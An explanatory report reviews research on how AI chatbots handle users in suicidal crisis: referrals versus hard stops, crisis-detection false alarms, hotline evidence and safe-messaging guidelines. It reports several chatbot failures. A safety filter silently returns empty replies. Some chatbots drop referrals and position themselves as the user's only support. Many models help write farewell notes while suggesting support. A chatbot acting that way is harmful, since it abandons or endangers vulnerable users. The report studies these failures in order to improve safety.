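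Freedenthal wants AI companies to employ mental health professionals who can take over when a user intends to act soon. Insel thinks of the chatbot as the front door to the mental health system. He wants "off-ramps" from it, including warm handoffs to crisis services and navigators who book appointments, and he cites a trial by Koko as a sign that a better-designed referral can increase uptake. Both proposals need far more staff than giving out a hotline number does, and Whiteside suggests that chatbot companies help pay for 988 so that it can take direct handoffs.

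### How current chatbots respond

These critics object to chatbots that give a crisis number instead of continuing the conversation. Few want chatbots to stop giving out the numbers, and a chatbot can easily show one and keep talking. Doing both might even satisfy the APA's demand that chatbots interrupt harmful conversations.

*Between Help and Harm*, an evaluation of how language models handle crises, supports referrals to helplines. But the models often gave generic or American contact details, even though the tests took place outside the United States. Such details are no use to people elsewhere and can undermine their trust.

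*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 recent models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation and set the criteria for a good reply by revising a list that an AI model had drafted. Three other AI models scored the replies. The median model met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%.

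| What clinicians wanted in a reply | Median model | Best model on this measure |
|---|---|---|
| No moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| No harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognition of the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Practical resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models rarely lectured anyone. They were much worse at calming a situation down, and several were reliably compassionate but failed most of the de-escalation criteria. The very low score for disclaimers matters less than it seems, because the drafting model had put a disclaimer on every list and clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply contained one.

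In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it left out at least one resource the clinician wanted, such as a particular service or safety step. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missing resource and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. If the sample is typical, the models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis.

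Rein and colleagues found one case worse than a hard stop, in which a safety filter on one model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. It did this in about a third of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in under 1% of those where the user was planning suicide. A test that only counted refusals would have passed all of these empty responses.

Apart from that filter, the complaint about canned referrals no longer describes most leading models. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbots gave a referral in 99.7% of first replies and asked about the user's safety in nearly three-quarters of first replies.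 After a refusal, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to keep talking in more than four-fifths of their replies.

The chatbots differed in how they handled the referral after the user refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated it after almost every refusal, much like the chatbot that frustrated Ajmani's respondent. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped it after the first refusal, though the Claude models kept asking about the user's safety. Eight chatbots dropped it immediately in at least half of their conversations. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one dropped the referral sooner.

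The sooner a chatbot stopped recommending other people, the more often it presented itself as the user's support, a problem that critics of the hard stop did not have in mind. Gatekeepers learn to do the opposite because their task is to connect the person to someone else.

Nepal and colleagues tested the models directly, without the extra instructions and filters that companies add to their apps, so their results would not show the effect of a hard stop built into an app. They do not claim to know how many times a chatbot should repeat a referral. A gatekeeper would ask what was putting the person off, such as the cost or a fear that the police would come. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help after a refusal included such a question.

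## What the evidence shows about referrals, detection and safe messaging

In a 2017 trial, Koko, which ran an online service where users helped one another cope with stress, asked people who seemed to be in crisis what was discouraging them from using a referral. The trial is still the main evidence on whether people use the crisis services that software recommends.

### Do people use the number?

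*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports a trial on Koko. Koko's software randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the service. A classifier, with human moderators for the doubtful cases, then identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis. Both versions showed them a list of crisis services, and one also had a simple bot ask how likely they were to use the list. Only 21.8% answered "very likely".

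The bot asked the rest what was stopping them. Just over half only wanted to chat, 43% did not want anyone to call the police, and 31% felt their thoughts were too intense. When a user tapped on a reason, the bot showed a short message that took the concern seriously and corrected any misconception behind it. People who did not want the police called, for instance, read that active rescue happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

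Five hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the group given the extra exercise said yes, compared with 39.8% of the group that saw only the list.

Those percentages leave out the 59% who never replied. If none of them used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. No one checked whether the people who said yes had made contact, and there is some reason to doubt their answers, because about 41% of respondents who had told Koko that it flagged them by mistake later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of these people had been in crisis, but some may have given a wrong answer.

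Both groups received the list, so even at face value the trial tests only the effect of adding the exercise to a referral. In the group with the exercise, 18.5% of respondents said they had used a text line and 5.2% a suicide hotline, so a chatbot that offers only a number to call may not reach people who would rather text.

The Dutch suicide prevention helpline later ran a similar study that counted clicks instead of asking people what they had done. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,222 visitors to the helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to get in touch. Each chose a reason for their reluctance. Half then read a message written for that reason, with quotations from counsellors and a past user, and the other half read general advice. At the end, they all chose between buttons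 marked "exit" and "helpline".

Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. The message made no measurable difference to what people did, though those who read it rated themselves more likely to make contact later. This is a reason to be cautious about the self-reports in the Koko trial, even though those were about past behaviour rather than intentions.

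The two results may not conflict. Both Dutch groups had to say why they were reluctant, but only one of Koko's groups did, so asking people why they are reluctant may help more than responding to their reasons. The design of the Dutch page may also have helped. About a third of those who finished the trial clicked through to the page about contacting the helpline, compared with fewer than 10% of people who ordinarily take its self-test. However, the trial participants had volunteered for a study and may have been more willing than most.

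No comparable trial seems to exist for a modern chatbot. The closest study, which had no comparison group, is of a mental-health chatbot called Sona. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a system in which clinicians contacted users instead of waiting for them to call. An alert went to staff when someone reported suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire or, in the second phase, in conversation. Staff first tried to reach the person after about 11 minutes on average. They reached 31% of the people who triggered alerts in the first phase and 42% in the second, when they also sent text messages.

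These figures are discouraging for advocates of warm handoffs, since most people did not respond even when a clinician tried to reach them. But the calls do not seem to have driven people away. Of the 56 people whom staff never reached in the first phase, 48 had at least one more conversation with Sona. In interviews, users said they appreciated the human contact but had not expected it, even when they remembered the app's warning that someone might call.

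### What happens to people who reach a hotline

For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 adults who had called the Lifeline while suicidal in 2020 and 2021. Almost 98% said the call had helped them, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, at least to some extent. By the time of the interview, on average about two weeks after the call, 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again.

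The study had no control group, and counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services, so it provides little evidence about active rescue. Its findings on how counsellors handled the calls are more relevant to chatbots. Callers who felt that the counsellor had listened to them and worked on the problem with them gave the call more credit, and fewer of them had suicidal thoughts afterwards. The same callers rated both the counsellor and the call, which may exaggerate this link. Referral for mental health treatment had no significant link with any outcome, which gives little support to the idea that a referral helps by itself.

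Many callers do not follow up such a referral. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* includes an earlier study of the Lifeline in which 44% of the callers who received a referral went on to use mental health care. Callers' own attitudes, the cost and the way services are organised were all barriers.

Research on hotlines is weak overall. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, found 33 studies and rated 80% of them at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials. The stronger one compared counsellors who had taken a suicide intervention course with counsellors who had not, and callers seemed less suicidal by the end of calls with the trained group. The trial supports training counsellors, but it does not show how callers would have fared without a hotline. Turning suicidal callers away to test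 that would be hard to justify ethically.

An April 2026 study in JAMA estimated that suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 were 11% below the expected number after the 988 hotline launched in July 2022, or about 4,400 fewer deaths by the end of 2024. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that deaths fell by 18.2% in the states where use of the hotline grew most, and by 10.6% in those where it grew least. Shastri's *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026) reports that the researchers saw no similar change in England, but could not be certain that 988 was the sole cause. The larger fall in states where use grew most makes it plausible that the hotline helped, but the 10.6% fall where it grew least suggests that something else was reducing deaths too.

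Satisfaction surveys and death rates can both hide harm to particular callers. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem with 988* (2024) accuses 988 of violating callers' consent and of dodging requests for public data. Trans Lifeline runs its own hotline and wants police kept out of crisis care. Gould's figures cannot settle the complaint about consent, because the study left out the callers most likely to have had their consent violated.

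Some studies have examined whether people use a crisis service after software suggests it, and others have examined how callers fare, but none seems to have connected the two. Nobody has compared chatbot users who receive a referral with similar users who do not, to see which group does better in the following weeks. Nor has anyone randomly assigned users to a hard stop or to a referral that leaves the conversation open. The APA's referral requirement and its critics' fear of abandonment therefore both rest on inference. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) similarly noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms show them automatically.

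### The basis of safe-messaging guidelines

Safe-messaging guidelines give companies another reason to show a crisis line number, but most of the research behind the guidelines concerns news coverage of suicide. In 2020 the suicide researcher Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of that coverage. Suicides rose by 13% on average in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. The researchers found no clear effect from general reporting on suicide.

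These results are good evidence for leaving out methods and for restraint about celebrity deaths, but weaker evidence for treating any mention of suicide as dangerous. They also come from observational studies, because researchers can't randomly assign which countries hear about a celebrity's death.

Some media coverage of suicide may help. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues later pooled trials in which people read or watched stories about someone who had come through a suicidal crisis. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly among vulnerable participants, but the stories had no clear effect on their willingness to seek help.

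There is much less evidence for adding a hotline number. Perhaps the best comes from a 2017 song by the American rapper Logic, titled with what was then the Lifeline's number. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that in the weeks when the song got the most attention, calls to the Lifeline were about 7% higher than expected and suicides about 5% lower. But the song also tells the story of a caller who recovers, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the number from that of the story.

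The guidelines' advice on suicide methods applies easily to a chatbot, and arguably matters more when the only reader has just disclosed suicidal thoughts. The advice on hotline numbers applies less directly. A newspaper prints a number because it cannot tell which readers are at risk or ask them anything, and readers can still finish the article. The closest equivalent in a chatbot is a number shown alongside a reply. Nothing in the guidelines' evidence on news coverage supports ending a conversation.

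Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can also ask people whether they are having suicidal thoughts. In 2014 Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found that none reported a significant rise in suicidal thoughts after researchers asked people about them. Judd and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly 50 years of prevention research, in which interventions that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided the subject. This research covers interviews, questionnaires and treatment, so it is not evidence that a chatbot asks well.

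### How often detection misfires

Most of a detector's flags are likely to be false alarms, because so few users are at risk. If 0.15% of users are at risk, which is OpenAI's figure, and a hypothetical detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about one flag in eight would be correct.

Catching the remaining 5% would barely change that proportion. Reducing false alarms or using the detector where more people are at risk would help far more. The last row of the table uses a risk of 4%, roughly the share of conversations that an AI judge rated high-risk in a study of one mental-health chatbot.

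| Illustrative case, per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% at risk, 1% of the rest wrongly flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% at risk, 0.1% of the rest wrongly flagged | 1,425 | about 1,000 | 59% |
| 4% at risk, 1% of the rest wrongly flagged | 38,000 | 9,600 | 80% |

Real detectors may have a lower false-positive rate than the 1% in the first row, but not by enough to solve the problem. Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's detector on conversations that clinical experts had already classified. It caught all 58 that showed active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of the 309 that showed no sign of risk. If it did equally well among ChatGPT's users, fewer than one in five of its flags would be right. It would probably do worse, because the test left out ambiguous conversations.

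When Sona's staff followed up alerts in the second phase, 42% of their completed assessments found no recent suicidal thoughts or past attempts. Most of these alerts came from the questionnaire, not the conversation detector. Some people may have felt better by the time a clinician reached them, or may have been less frank with a stranger. Saltz and Leibowicz write that clinicians disagree about whether to sort people by risk at all. A person labeled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, and one labeled "high-risk" may suffer harm in the mental health system after the crisis has passed.

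The harm from a false alarm depends on what the chatbot does next. If it shows a crisis line number and asks whether the user is safe, the 9,985 people in the table's first row see a message they don't need. A hard stop would end the conversation for all of them, including people who are bereaved or asking how to help a friend. Because false alarms do little harm when the chatbot only offers help, the developer can make the detector more sensitive and miss fewer people at risk.

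Bentley, Belli and colleagues use similar reasoning in VERA-MH, an automated safety test for chatbots (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*). Its scoring guide rates a false alarm as "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and a missed risk as "high potential for harm". Clinicians who used the guide on 90 simulated conversations mostly agreed with one another, which suggests that the guide is clear, but not that false alarms are harmless. The low rating makes sense when a false alarm leads to an unnecessary question, but not when it leads to a hard stop or a visit from the police.

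### What counts as a missed case

Missed cases are harder to count. Slingshot, the company that built the chatbot Ash for psychological support, used an AI judge to review 20,000 real conversations, and Insel reports that the judge flagged 800 as high-risk. Ash's own safety classifier had caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and considered 80 of them high-risk, but Ash had given an appropriate crisis response in 77 of the 80. That left three failures among the 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38%.

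The 0.38% counts only conversations in which the classifier missed the risk and the chatbot also failed to respond well. If the 456 conversations the classifier caught were all truly high-risk, it missed 80 of 536, or about 15%. The 800 conversations also include 264 that the clinicians did not consider high-risk, which makes the failure rate look lower.

The low figure is fair for judging only the chatbot's replies, but 15% is more relevant if a company relies on the classifier to show a banner or alert a person. Both could be too low, because the clinicians reviewed none of the 19,200 conversations that the AI judge had passed. Insel finds the results reassuring but acknowledges that the judge may have missed some cases. The results support having two layers of protection, since the chatbot responded well to nearly all the cases its classifier missed.

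### Referrals alongside harmful help

A chatbot can also detect distress, recommend help and still give a dangerous reply. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of dozens of models in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulations more lifelike.

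Axios' *Study* reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. That is a clear improvement on the results of an older test, cited in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, in which none of 29 chatbots gave an adequate crisis response. But most models in Transluce's evaluation were still too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Increasingly, models suggested that the user seek support and supplied the harmful material in the same reply.

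Older models were more likely to supply harmful content without suggesting any support, so even replies that contain both are progress. But a company that checked only for a hotline number would count those replies as safe. DistressBench avoids this mistake by scoring harmful content separately from practical resources.

Mixed replies are also the best argument for a hard stop, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss the subject cannot supply the material. A chatbot could protect users equally well by refusing the request and continuing to talk, but only if it detected that the request was dangerous. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that". A hard stop would also depend on the system detecting the danger.
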